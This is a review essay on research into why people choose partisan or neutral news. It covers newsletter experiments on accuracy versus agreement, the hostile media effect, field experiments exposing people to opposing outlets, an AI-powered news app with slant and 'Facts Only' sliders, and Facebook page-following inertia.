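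For Biden voters alone, the weight on perceived accuracy (α) is 0.204 and the weight on perceived agreement (β) is 0.374. The left-slanted article lowered perceived accuracy by 0.72 and raised perceived agreement by about 0.31. These effects nearly cancelled out, changing the newsletter's appeal by 0.204 × (−0.72) + 0.374 × 0.31, or about −0.03. The right-slanted article lowered both perceptions, and the same formula gives −0.50. For Trump voters, the estimate of β is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In an unplanned analysis, Biden voters without a college degree seemed to choose almost entirely based on agreement, while those with a degree gave accuracy and agreement about equal weight.

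Few subscribers described their choice in these terms. Subscribers who had heard about a slanted article were 63 percent less likely to mention unbiased news as a reason for signing up, and more likely to give a generic reason. The researchers suggest that people choose reasons that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. Alternatively, the slanted articles may have attracted subscribers who never cared much about bias.

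*Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2019), an earlier round of this research, had more surprising results. Some participants learned that the *New York Times* had reported both of the budget office's figures on the Republican health plan. They came to expect fuller reporting from the *Times*, yet the share who wanted a free *Times* article fell by 3.5 percentage points, or 12 percent. In another experiment, learning that CNN had made a false claim about Trump lowered people's opinion of its reporting but not their demand for a CNN article.

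The researchers later replaced this paper with the *Boston Herald* study, in which everyone learns how the newspaper covered the report. In the original *Times* experiment, the comparison group never learned this, and curiosity might have made them more eager to read the newspaper. The 2019 paper includes a replication designed to address curiosity, so its results still count against the idea that people want only accuracy, but the newer design tests that idea more cleanly.

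### Fact-checks and opinion shows

Researchers can also separate the motives by making a source more accurate and seeing who wants it. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered American Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and varied whether it came with fact-checking. When the stories came from a left-leaning outlet, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but barely changed overall demand.

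*Do people demand fact-checked news?* found that fact-checking had a small average effect on demand. Readers who care about accuracy might still see little need for a fact-check if they already trust the outlet. That trust does not explain the differences by ideology as easily. Fact-checking increased demand among moderate Democrats and reduced it among those with strong ideological views. A check that only removed errors should not have put off readers who wanted accuracy. Those with strong views may have expected it to spoil stories they would have enjoyed, although some may have distrusted the checking itself.

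Chopra and colleagues report that fact-checking raised demand among all groups of Democrats when the stories came from an outlet that didn't share their politics. Either motive could explain this, since fact-checking reassures readers who doubt the outlet's accuracy and may also lead readers who dislike its slant to expect less of it. The experiment included no Republicans, so it can't show whether they would react the same way.

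Money can also strengthen the motive to be accurate. In everyday life, a mistaken belief about unemployment has almost no consequences for a television viewer. Bursztyn and colleagues offered rewards for learning facts, but viewers still chose opinion programmes. If these viewers expected to learn more from the straight news, they gave up a chance of a reward to watch something they liked better.

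They may not have expected that. A viewer who trusts a host could reasonably turn to that host to find out what is going on, as the paper's title, *Opinions as Facts*, implies. Asking viewers beforehand which programme would best prepare them for a factual question would help distinguish these cases. Viewers may also like opinion programmes without wanting to hear their own views. Capozza and colleagues describe the taste for opinion as a preference for interpretation, and someone who finds the news confusing may want an explanation more than agreement.

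### When neutral coverage looks hostile

A reader who sincerely wants a neutral source can also end up with a like-minded one. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Researchers now call this the hostile media effect.

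Partisans might notice and remember mainly the parts of a report that hurt their own side. Or they might agree about what the report contains but disagree about what would be fair. To someone who is sure that one side is right, giving both sides equal time seems to favour the side that is wrong.

Suppose slant runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and people perceive an outlet's slant as its true slant minus 0.3 times their own position. Ana, at −0.8, sees a neutral outlet as leaning right by 0.24, and an outlet that leans left by 0.24 as neutral. If she picks the left-leaning outlet and tells a pollster that she prefers news without a point of view, her choice and her answer are both sincere. Ben, at 0.8, would pick an outlet that leans right by 0.24 for the same reason. The users who see an agreeing chatbot as unbiased may be misjudging its slant in the same way.

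As in the Bayesian example, Ana wants fair and accurate news and ends up with news that agrees with her. But there she reasoned correctly from uncertain beliefs, whereas here she misperceives the article itself. Showing her the outlet's accuracy record might help in the first case but fail in the second, if she thinks the people who compiled the record are biased too.

Chopra and colleagues asked a separate group of 388 people why the *Herald* had covered the budget office's reports as it did. Telling people that the paper had reported only the jobs figure, rather than both figures, raised the share who blamed political bias by 51 percentage points among Biden voters and 27 points among Trump voters. For the article that favoured the Democrats, the rises were 49 and 44 points, a much smaller partisan gap. Only 12 percent of those told about a balanced article mentioned bias. Participants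 had just read both official figures, so they could see that the balanced article had left neither out. Readers usually can't tell this about an article, and they may be more likely to see balanced coverage as hostile when they can't.

### What the experiments cannot separate

The newsletter experiments depend on participants' own ratings of accuracy and slant, given after they decided whether to sign up. Someone who had just subscribed might have called the *Herald* accurate to seem consistent. Chopra and colleagues therefore ran another survey in which 1,910 people rated the newsletter without being offered it. About a third of them had taken part in the main experiments a few months earlier. When the researchers used these ratings instead, accuracy and agreement still had roughly equal weight.

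It is harder to rule out that people found the slanted article more useful. Wing Suen (2004) showed that a reader with limited time may sensibly want a newspaper to pick out the facts that matter most for their decisions. If Ana cares only about how a health plan affects the uninsured, an article that omits the deficit saves her time. Only 2 percent of the people who heard about slanted coverage explained it this way, while 54 percent called it political bias. But the researchers acknowledge that these answers capture only the motives people are aware of and can put into words.

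People may also trust an outlet partly because its news comforts them. Capozza and colleagues cite an experiment by Thaler (2024) that found politically motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence partly by what they would like to be true. If Ana trusts an outlet because it feels good to believe it, the newsletter model counts her trust as a concern for accuracy. The opposite error is also possible, because a five-point scale can miss part of the difference in how much people trust two outlets, and the model may then attribute that part to a taste for agreement. An experiment that changes what people believe about an outlet can't show how they first came to trust it.

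How much each motive matters probably also depends on the subject. The *Herald* newsletter was free, covered economic policy and attracted fewer than one participant in five. Chopra and colleagues expect accuracy to matter more in areas such as financial news, where readers can lose money through their own mistakes. A voter who is wrong about the minimum wage shares the consequences with everyone else. Even for political news, trust may explain more than the newsletter experiments suggest, since few people asked for their own side's slant when an app let them customise articles.

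## What happens when people are brought to read or watch the other side?

People often turn down news they have never tried. Peterson and Kagalwala argue that people judge the other party's outlets by negative and inaccurate stereotypes. If so, when Ana skips a newspaper that sides with landlords, her choice reflects what she expects of it, and reading it for a month might change her mind.

Four field experiments exposed people to news they would usually have missed. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) offered Facebook users new outlets to follow. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) gave students in Beijing a way around China's internet censorship. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not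 Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) changed what Facebook showed people during an American election.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 37,494 American Facebook users, recruited through ads | Offered up to four liberal outlets, up to four conservative ones, or none | One offer in early 2018, with a follow-up survey about two months later |
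| Broockman and Kalla | 763 regular Fox News viewers, found through data from smart televisions | Paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN | Just under four weeks in 2020 |
| Chen and Yang | 1,807 students at two Beijing universities, recruited by email and WeChat | Gave some free access to blocked websites, with or without encouragement to read foreign news | 18 months of access, with encouragement in the first four |
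| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 American Facebook users | Cut content from like-minded sources by about a third | Three months in 2020 |

Someone can accept an offer of news from the other side and never read it, or read it for a month, learn from it and then go straight back to their usual source.

### Accepting the offer

At the end of a survey, Levy showed participants the outlets with Facebook's usual "Like Page" button. The liberal list was normally HuffPost, MSNBC, the *New York Times* and Slate, and the conservative list was normally Fox News, the *National Review*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times*. Levy told participants that subscribing could expose them to new perspectives, but didn't pay them to subscribe. Among those offered like-minded outlets, 59 percent subscribed to at least one, compared with 48 percent of those offered opposing outlets.

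Participants preferred their own side, but almost half accepted something from the other. Accepting was easy because it took one free click, and the mention of new perspectives may have made it seem the right thing to do. The participants were also unusually willing, since fewer than 4 percent of the about 979,000 users who saw the recruitment ads finished the survey.

Students in Beijing were less interested in blocked websites than they appeared to be. Chen and Yang gave students a free subscription, worth $25 a month, to a tool that opened these sites. Only 55 percent of those who got it without encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders. Students didn't ignore free gifts in general, since 86 percent of the 100 students who were given a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week.

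The other two experiments can't show how many people would accept such an offer. Broockman and Kalla randomized only viewers who had already agreed to watch CNN for money, and in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook itself changed the feeds.

Some people who refuse opposing news may be wrong about how it would make them feel. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies with 2,455 participants in total. Clinton voters predicted how bad they would feel while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address, then watched it and felt less bad than they had predicted. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators.

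People made this error because they underestimated how much of the other side's views they would agree with. Ana might expect a landlord's speech to infuriate her, then find that she accepts half of its points about repair costs. Minson and Dorison reviewed explanations for why opposing views are unpleasant and found the most support for naive realism, the illusion that one sees the world objectively. A person under that illusion would expect opponents to have little worth agreeing with.

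When Dorison and colleagues corrected people's forecasts, selective exposure fell by 24 to 34 percent. Mistaken forecasts therefore explain part of it, but about two-thirds or more remained.

### Reading and watching

To see what people did after subscribing, Levy analysed 1,835 participants who had installed a browser extension that recorded their Facebook feeds and visits to news sites. The table gives the effects of the offer over the first two weeks, averaged over everyone who received it, including people who didn't subscribe. The baselines come from the control group.

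| Outlets offered | Extra posts seen | Baseline visits to the outlets' sites | Extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 64 | 13.21 | 2.72 (21%) |
| Opposing | 31 | 1.70 | 1.34 (79%) |

Like-minded outlets gained about twice as many visits as opposing outlets, but they also gained about twice as many posts in the feed. Both kinds of outlet therefore gained roughly four visits per hundred extra posts. This ratio is crude because some of the visits didn't come through Facebook. But Levy also found that, for posts in the same position in the feed, participants were as likely to click on a newly followed outlet as on any other. Most of the gap in reading therefore came from the difference in how many posts appeared in participants' feeds.

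To explain the gap in posts, Levy splits the number a person sees into three factors:

posts seen = subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × total posts viewed

Suppose people offered opposing outlets follow one on average, and it supplies 1 percent of the 2,000 posts they scroll through. They see 20 posts from it. Suppose people offered like-minded outlets follow 1.25 on average, and each supplies 1.5 percent of 2,200 posts. They see about 41 posts from those outlets, or 21 more. If the first group's outlets each supplied 1.5 percent of the feed and nothing else changed, that group would see 10 more posts. Following 1.25 outlets would alone add 5, and scrolling through 2,200 posts would alone add 2. The remaining 4 or so appear only when the increases are combined, because the three factors multiply.

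Those numbers are invented, but the share of the feed, which Facebook's algorithm determines, was also the largest factor in the real data. The algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even when they had chosen to follow those outlets. It may have been responding to their past clicks, so this factor isn't entirely separate from their tastes. There was weaker evidence that people offered opposing outlets used Facebook less, which would give the company a commercial reason to filter out such posts.

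In Beijing, students who had a tool for reaching foreign news sites but no encouragement to read them spent almost no time on those sites. They used the tool for Google, YouTube and social media. Levy suggests that people consume much of their news passively, which would explain why Facebook users read outlets that appeared in their feeds while these students rarely read outlets they had to look for.

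Chen and Yang encouraged some students to read blocked news outlets in two stages. For two months, newsletters described the outlets and how differently they covered sensitive events, but reading barely changed. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. In this experiment, students started reading when a small payment gave them a reason to visit. Telling them about the outlets hadn't been enough, although Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look".

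The Fox viewers needed larger payments and watched far more. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that they had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and that the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week during the experiment. Broockman and Kalla explain in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview by Picot, that they paid only viewers who passed quizzes about the programmes. Viewers answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average, so they were evidently attentive. But because they were paid $15 an hour, the time they spent watching reveals little about whether they liked what they saw.

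### Changing views

Levy asked 17,635 participants about issues in the news, such as tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The slant of the outlets they had been offered made no detectable difference to their opinions, but it slightly changed their feelings about the other party. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of hostility towards the opposing party than people offered like-minded ones. For those who subscribed, Levy estimates an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

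The offer narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 0.58 degrees on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100. Nationally, that gap had widened by between 4 and 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016. The largest change was in whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view. Levy tentatively suggests that people learned some of the other side's arguments, and so understood its positions better without adopting them.

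The Fox viewers changed more, which is unsurprising because they had watched more than 20 hours of CNN. They became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and their ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a 100-point scale. They remained firmly conservative, and Picot reports no effect on how they voted.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to partisan coverage filtering, their term for a network leaving out stories that hurt its own side. Fox viewers who switched heard about failures in Trump's handling of the pandemic that Fox had hardly covered. CNN also filtered, giving little attention to Trump's part in the agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Because the viewers had exchanged one slant for another, the experiment shows what happens when people's sources become more mixed but provides little evidence about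 balanced content.

The changes in Beijing were even larger. By the end, encouraged students knew more about censored events, and their trust in China's central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. But their forecast for the Shanghai stock index was less accurate than the other students'. They predicted that it would end 2017 at about 3,046, some 317 points below the other students' forecast, and it closed at 3,307.

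Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight planned measures of attitudes, including hostility between parties. Levy, by contrast, estimated that a feed with equal amounts of like-minded and opposing news would narrow the thermometer gap by about 3.9 degrees. But the treatments differed: Levy added news outlets to people's feeds, while Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources of all kinds. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook, so much of the removed content was probably not about politics.

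### Demand after the encouragement ends

The quizzes in Beijing stopped in March 2016, but students kept their access until April 2017. Over that year, encouragement raised reading of the *New York Times* Chinese edition by 3.4 minutes a week, averaged over everyone with access, including those who never activated the tool. For comparison, Chen and Yang note that the newspaper's paying subscribers in America spent only 12.9 minutes a week on its site. The students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading time rose to more than two and a half times its average when the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, became news.

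When the free subscription ran out, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew it, at $4.50 a month for at least three months. Fewer than 1 percent of the students who had never had access bought a subscription. Some of the renewals were surely for Google and entertainment, because many students who had never read foreign news with the tool also wanted to keep it. Renewal was still significantly more common among the encouraged students.

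Levy offered some Facebook users liberal outlets and others conservative ones. The difference in slant between the news sites the two groups visited shrank over the first six weeks. Levy could still detect it after twelve weeks, though fewer people were sharing their data by then. Few people unsubscribed in the first two weeks, but staying subscribed takes no effort. Asking them to choose their pages again would help show whether they were still interested or just hadn't bothered to unsubscribe.

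Most of the Fox viewers went back to watching Fox. Three days after the payments stopped, their views still differed clearly from the control group's. Two months later, according to Lempinen, they had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla called the later data on opinions inconclusive in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, so the evidence for the return to Fox is stronger than the evidence for the return to old opinions.

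### Why the students kept reading and the Fox viewers went back

Chen and Yang explain their result with a model of someone who can learn what an unfamiliar option is worth only by trying it. Suppose Ana's usual newspaper is worth 5 to her each week, and she expects the landlords' paper to be worth 3. She has no reason to open it, so she will never learn its real value. If someone pays her to read it for a month and it turns out to be worth 6, she will keep reading it afterwards. If it turns out to be worth 4, she will go back to her usual paper, even though the landlords' paper was better than she expected.

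In both experiments, people's later opinions of the new source fit this model. The encouraged students came to see foreign outlets as more informative and trusted them more. Fox viewers became less confident that Fox would report Trump's mistakes, but Picot reports no change in their attitudes towards CNN. But Chen and Yang acknowledge that their design can't rule out other explanations, such as students forming a reading habit during the quizzes or the payments overcoming a one-time reluctance.

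No experiment has varied the other differences between the two studies one at a time, so we can only guess how much each matters. The students got news they could hardly find elsewhere, for a few minutes a week, and kept reading domestic news. The Fox viewers had to give up evenings with familiar hosts for a channel that Trump had attacked for years. The viewers had four weeks to get used to the change, while the students had four months of encouragement. The students also weren't necessarily reading the other side in a party contest. Many had started with little interest in foreign news, which may be easier to change than active dislike.

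Overestimating how bad CNN would make them feel probably doesn't explain much of the Fox viewers' behaviour. After watching 20 hours of CNN, they knew how it felt, and most still chose Fox.

The lasting change in the students' views may have depended on their continued reading. Chen and Yang gave the final survey just as the free access expired, after students had been able to read whatever they liked for more than a year. The Fox viewers' opinions moved back after most had returned to Fox, whose coverage, according to Broockman and Kalla, continually renews its viewers' partisan beliefs. The students' views might have faded too if their access had ended with the quizzes.

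## What do people choose when the choice is deliberate and easy to act on?

If Ana wanted calmer coverage of rent control, she would have to find an outlet, judge whether it was good and remember to visit it. Two field experiments removed most of that work. In one, readers moved a slider that changed how a news app wrote its articles. In the other, Facebook users went through a short list of news pages with a button next to each. Unlike the studies with the Beijing quizzes and the CNN payments, neither experiment paid people to pick a particular kind of news.

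### One event, several versions

For *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a phone app, TailorMadeTimes, to separate an event from the way an article presents it. A choice between newspapers doesn't separate them, because newspapers differ in topics as well as style and slant. The app took stories from the Associated Press and used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to write several versions of each.

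The default version, Regular, was a neutral summary of about 300 words. Users could move a slider to make the articles More Positive, More Negative, Entertaining or Less Complex. Some could also choose Liberal or Conservative versions, while others could choose Facts Only, which the app described as less opinionated. Users could apply only one change at a time, and it affected the whole app until they moved the slider again. The selection of stories stayed the same.

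In February 2025, for example, the app covered Republican lawmakers' unease about government cuts led by Elon Musk. The Conservative version described the lawmakers' "thoughtful concerns" about "ambitious" reforms. In the Liberal headline, the plan faced bipartisan criticism for overreach. The Facts Only version reported that lawmakers had expressed concerns, and left out the words "sweeping" and "billionaire," which appeared in the Regular version. Musk is a billionaire, so removing loaded language can also remove a fact.

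The researchers used AI models to compare 59,092 article versions, and found that the rewrites kept about 96 percent of the core facts. They also asked 1,169 people to compare rewrites with the Regular version, without labels. About 80 percent could tell which article was more entertaining, positive, negative or simple, and about 70 percent could identify the political and Facts Only versions. Guessing would give 50 percent.

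To test whether people wanted sliders, Chopra and colleagues described the app to 5,005 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. A third heard about the app without sliders, and the rest heard about it with them. Nobody earned anything by downloading it. Of those who heard about sliders, 9.6 percent downloaded the app and logged in, compared with 6.8 percent of the others, an increase of about 40 percent. The rate was almost the same whether the sliders included political versions (9.4 percent) or Facts Only (9.7 percent). More than nine in ten people in both groups turned the app down, and those who took it spent only about two minutes in it on the first day.

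### What people did with the sliders

In the main experiment, the researchers paid users $2 for installing the app and turning on notifications, and $1 for each day in a ten-day period on which they read at least three articles. Users earned nothing for touching the sliders and didn't learn about them until after logging in. Of the 3,478 users, 747 could choose political versions, 718 could choose Facts Only, and 2,013 had no sliders. Users read for about four minutes a day on average.

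The table shows how the two groups with sliders divided their reading time over the ten days.

| Version | Group with political versions | Group with Facts Only |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (the default) | 37% | 18% |
| Facts Only | Not available | 46% |
| Liberal | 17% | Not available |
| Conservative | 8% | Not available |
| The other four versions combined | 38% | 36% |

Facts Only was the most popular choice among both Democrats and Republicans, and among both heavy and light news readers. Democrats spent 24 percent of their time on the Liberal version, and Republicans spent 25 percent of theirs on the Conservative one. Hardly anyone used the political versions to see how the other side would tell a story.

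These percentages are shares of time, but they probably come close to shares of people, because users tried a few settings at first and then mostly stuck with one. So the 24 percent probably means that about a quarter of Democrats settled on the Liberal version, rather than that every Democrat used it for a quarter of their reading.

No group had both Facts Only and its own side's version on the slider. The four versions that both groups had took up about the same share of time in each, so Facts Only mostly drew time that would otherwise have gone to the political versions (25 points) and to Regular (19 points). Some people who would have picked their own side's version seem to have been content with Facts Only when that version wasn't available. It is still unknown whether they would prefer Facts Only if they had both.

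The two groups also read different news. The registered plan, *AI Customization and the Market for News* (Chopra, 2024), described one group with sliders and seven groups without, none of which had Facts Only. The researchers added the Facts Only version in early 2025, after their first round had attracted 1,439 users instead of the planned 2,500. More than half of the users with political versions joined in that first round, around the presidential election, when interest in partisan news may have been unusually high.

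The experiment also compared people's choices with complaints they had made before they knew about the sliders. Those who thought the news was too opinionated spent more time on Facts Only, and those who thought it was too conservative spent more time on the Liberal version. The links were modest. When the complaint about opinion was one standard deviation stronger, time on Facts Only was 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations higher. For the complaint about conservative news, time on the Liberal version was about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

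More Negative accounted for only 2 percent of the time in the group with political versions, although headline experiments show that negative words attract clicks. Chopra and colleagues infer that people click on negative news in the moment without really wanting it. But readers may want to know about bad events without wanting an app to make every event sound worse. For example, the More Negative headline about Musk's cuts described them as sparking "chaos", a word the Regular headline didn't use.

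### Readers without sliders

Each user without sliders got one version of every article, chosen at random and without a label, and didn't know that other versions existed. After the daily payments stopped, these users read about the same amount whichever version they had. When the researchers compared six of the versions, adjusting for the size of each group, Facts Only accounted for 21 percent of the reading time, More Negative for almost as much, and More Positive for 12 percent. Equal reading would have given each version about 17 percent.

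Users without sliders could only decide how much to read, and most of them apparently didn't read less because of the tone. This is consistent with the choices that people made with sliders. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every time, yet drink just as much coffee in an office that has no tea. An engineer who had only the reading times of users without sliders would conclude that readers hardly care whether the news is alarmist.

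Users did care, according to the survey after the ten days. Those who could choose Facts Only were more satisfied with their news than users without sliders, by 0.19 standard deviations. For users who could choose political versions, the difference was 0.09. Users who had received the Conservative, More Negative, More Positive or Entertaining version without asking for it were the least satisfied.

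Users who received the Regular, Less Complex or Facts Only version were about as satisfied as those with sliders, so the sliders helped mostly by sparing people versions they disliked. The sliders had no clear benefit over a plain summary of an Associated Press story, and people found the app with sliders more complicated.

Being able to customise the news had no measurable effect on political polarization, either in people's feelings about the other party or in their positions on five issues such as immigration and gun control. It also didn't affect their scores on a news quiz. Both results are unsurprising, because every version covered the same events and the typical user read for only about 40 minutes over the ten days. By comparison, the Fox viewers who changed some of their views had watched more than 20 hours of CNN.

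### The pages people follow on Facebook

Readers of the app made a fresh choice, but most people already have news sources. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) studied how well those sources match what people want. In early 2025 they recruited 3,353 American Facebook users who followed at least one news page. Participants let the researchers see which pages they followed, and marked on a grid the average slant and reliability they would ideally like those pages to have. The reliability scores, from 0 to 100, came from NewsGuard, which rates news sites on their journalistic standards.

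On average, people's pages were more partisan and less reliable than they wanted. The gap in slant was 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, roughly the distance between MSNBC and the *New York Times*. The gap in reliability was 15 points. People had a fair idea of how partisan their pages were, but a poor idea of their reliability. Among those whose pages averaged below 60 for reliability, 31 percent thought the average was above 80.

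Few participants had chosen their pages carefully. When asked how they usually came to follow a news page, 55 percent said they had seen someone share a post from it, 17 percent said Facebook had suggested it, and only 28 percent said they had looked for it. Seventy percent couldn't remember the last news page they had followed. Of those who thought they could, 8 percent named the right one.

Economists usually assume that people's news sources reflect their tastes and their beliefs about each source. Braghieri and colleagues contrast this with passive choice, in which people pick up sources by chance and seldom reconsider them, a tendency called inertia. For example, someone might follow a tenants' campaign page because a friend once shared a post from it. Years later, they would appear loyal to the page even if they had never thought about it again.

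If people already follow the pages they like best, a list of buttons should change little, but new information about a page's reliability should lead them to follow or drop some pages. If people choose passively, the buttons should change which pages they follow even without new information, and information should have little effect unless they get it while they are choosing.

### Buttons and information

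A week after the first survey, the researchers randomly assigned 2,182 participants to six groups. Participants in four of the groups saw a list of 12 news pages they didn't follow and up to 12 that they did. They could follow or unfollow any page with one click, but nobody encouraged them to. Any change took effect on their real Facebook accounts.

The table shows the results for five groups right after this survey. Slant here is the distance of a person's average page from the centre, so a slant of 0 means left and right cancel out.

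| Group | Buttons | Information about pages | Effect on slant | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | None | (average 0.45) | (average 86.5) |
| Buttons only | Yes | None | −0.058 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Buttons and slant | Yes | Slant | −0.052 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Buttons and reliability | Yes | Reliability | −0.073 | +2.5 |
| Reliability only | No | Reliability | −0.001 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |

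In the group that got only the buttons, 71 percent of people followed or unfollowed at least one page. By the end of the experiment, people in that group had added an average of 1.90 pages, compared with 0.09 in the group that got only information. People who got only information learned from it, since they later guessed the reliability of well-known outlets more accurately, but they didn't act on it. The same information improved people's choices when it came with the buttons.

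This is strong evidence for passive choice. Clicking takes too little effort to explain why people hadn't changed their pages earlier. The researchers estimate that following a page takes about three seconds, worth 2.5 cents at the participants' rate of pay. But this estimate leaves out the effort of thinking of outlets to consider, which the list also saved them. People may also reasonably never review their pages, if slightly better ones would improve their day very little. In either case, the pages they follow are poor evidence of what they would pick from a good list.

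The changes brought people closer to the ideals they had marked a week earlier. In the group that got only the buttons, the distance to the ideal slant fell by 0.12 standard deviations and the distance to the ideal reliability by 0.05. The shifts were small, partly because most people changed only a few pages. With the same number of changes, the best possible picks from the list would have reduced the distance to the ideal slant by less than twice as much. Four weeks later, people who had used the buttons trusted the news in their feeds slightly more than the control group did, and there was weaker evidence that they were more satisfied with it.

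### Mixed pages and the list on offer

Average slant can fall without anyone following any centrist pages, because left-leaning and right-leaning pages cancel out. The typical page that participants followed was no closer to the centre than before, but among people whose pages had leaned one way, the share of pages from the other side rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent. Participants had marked only an average on the grid, so a person who marked a point near the centre may have wanted centrist outlets or a mixture of left and right. The researchers counted a move towards either as progress.

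The list also influenced the result. It normally offered two outlets for each combination of slant (conservative, moderate or liberal) and reliability (higher or lower), including Fox News, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Mother Jones* and the *New York Times*. The average slant of the 12 standard outlets is almost exactly zero. If someone follows six pages with an average slant of −0.45 and adds two from this list at random, their average will typically move to about −0.34, a change of 0.11. That is about twice the actual effect of the buttons.

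This rough comparison suggests that people favoured their own side when picking from the list, but not exclusively. The researchers' simulations likewise rule out purely random picks and random picks from like-minded outlets. People would probably have made more partisan choices from a less balanced list. In the four weeks after the survey, only 6.3 percent of the people who got just the buttons added a news outlet that hadn't been on the list. In an earlier article, also titled *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) acknowledge that the pages people follow depend on the outlets on offer as well as on their preferences.

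The list left out outlets that scored below 60 for reliability because the researchers didn't want to promote misinformation. In the plan for the experiment, *Demand for Online News, Inertia, and Misperceptions*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) warned that this could raise average reliability automatically. It didn't, since random picks from the list would have slightly lowered the average. But we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have chosen an unreliable outlet if the list had included one.

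### Choosing without an audience

People who know that researchers can see their choices may pick what they think the researchers want. To test for this, the researchers gave the sixth group the buttons and the reliability information, but promised that they would no longer see which pages participants followed. The researchers gave up their access to this data, and participants could also revoke that access themselves.

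Four weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly asked for access again, and 99 percent of those who took the final survey agreed. Facebook records when a person followed each page, so the researchers could see the earlier choices. Average reliability had risen by 1.8 points in this group and by 2.3 points in the group that had made the same choices under observation. Slant had fallen by 0.078 and 0.069, respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, so a wish to please the researchers probably explains little of the effect.

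The test was limited because it copied only the group that saw reliability scores, with no unobserved version of the group that got only the buttons. The researchers also couldn't detect pages that someone had followed and then dropped before they regained access. And people who choose in private may still want to live up to their own idea of a good reader, especially if a survey has just asked them to describe their ideal news sources. The control group answered that question too and barely changed its pages, so the question wasn't enough by itself, but it may have made the buttons more effective.

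Levy's earlier experiment left open whether people kept the pages they had added because they liked them or because they never got round to unfollowing them. Braghieri and colleagues addressed this by showing participants the same buttons again in the final survey. People had dropped only 5 percent of the pages they had added, so they probably hadn't followed most of them out of passing curiosity.

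Participants also visited some of the outlets they had followed. About 500 of them let the researchers record their visits to news sites on a computer. Access to the buttons made people 19.5 percentage points more likely to follow any given outlet on the list, and about 2 points more likely to visit its website in the next month. If the buttons affected visits only by leading people to follow pages, following a page raised the chance of a visit by about 10 points (2 divided by 0.195). In the control group, that chance was 9 percent. The effect on the total number of visits was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so it's less clear that people read the new outlets regularly.

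### Do these choices show what people really want?

Chopra and colleagues conclude that the popularity of Facts Only reflects people's "true preferences". Their experiment is better evidence than a survey answer, because users got the version they picked. But the names may have influenced their choice. "Facts Only" is a flattering name, since few people like to think they want more than the facts, and "Regular" sounds dull by comparison.

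After the payments ended, the "Facts Only" version got about half of the reading time when people could choose it by name. It got 21 percent of the time in the comparison of unlabelled versions. Comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because users without sliders weren't choosing between versions. A cleaner test would give some users the Regular articles under the name "Facts Only". If those articles were just as popular, the name would explain most of the version's appeal.

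Some evidence suggests that people liked the articles too. Among users who received Facts Only without a label, those who had complained about opinionated news spent more time in the app after the payments stopped. No other version showed this pattern. But people who received unlabelled Regular articles were also about as satisfied as people who had sliders. The Associated Press already uses little opinion, so there may have been little for the rewrite to remove.

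Inertia also limits what we can infer from the time shares. A user who picked Facts Only on the first day and never moved the slider again would add ten days of reading to its total with one decision. Braghieri and colleagues see this persistence as an advantage of their method, because a deliberate choice keeps affecting what someone reads later. But reading time that follows from one choice is weaker evidence of preference than the same amount spread over many fresh choices.

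The payments are less of a concern, because the researchers didn't pay users to choose any particular version, and Facts Only stayed just as popular after the payments ended. But many of the less interested readers had left by then. The analysis of that period covers 499 of the 718 users who could choose Facts Only and 390 of the 747 who could choose political versions.

Who took part matters more. Only 3,478 of the 17,854 people who answered the recruitment survey ended up using the app. The invitation promised essential information, quickly and clearly, with facts that stayed true to the Associated Press, so people who enjoy fiery commentary would have had little reason to sign up. Users were also more educated than Americans in general, and people who trusted AI were more likely to join.

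The Facebook sample was also 73 percent female and 94 percent white, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than three to one. Weighting the results to resemble the American population left the effect on slant about the same or somewhat larger. But weighting can't account for the people the researchers excluded because they followed no news pages, who made up nearly half of the users whose pages were checked.

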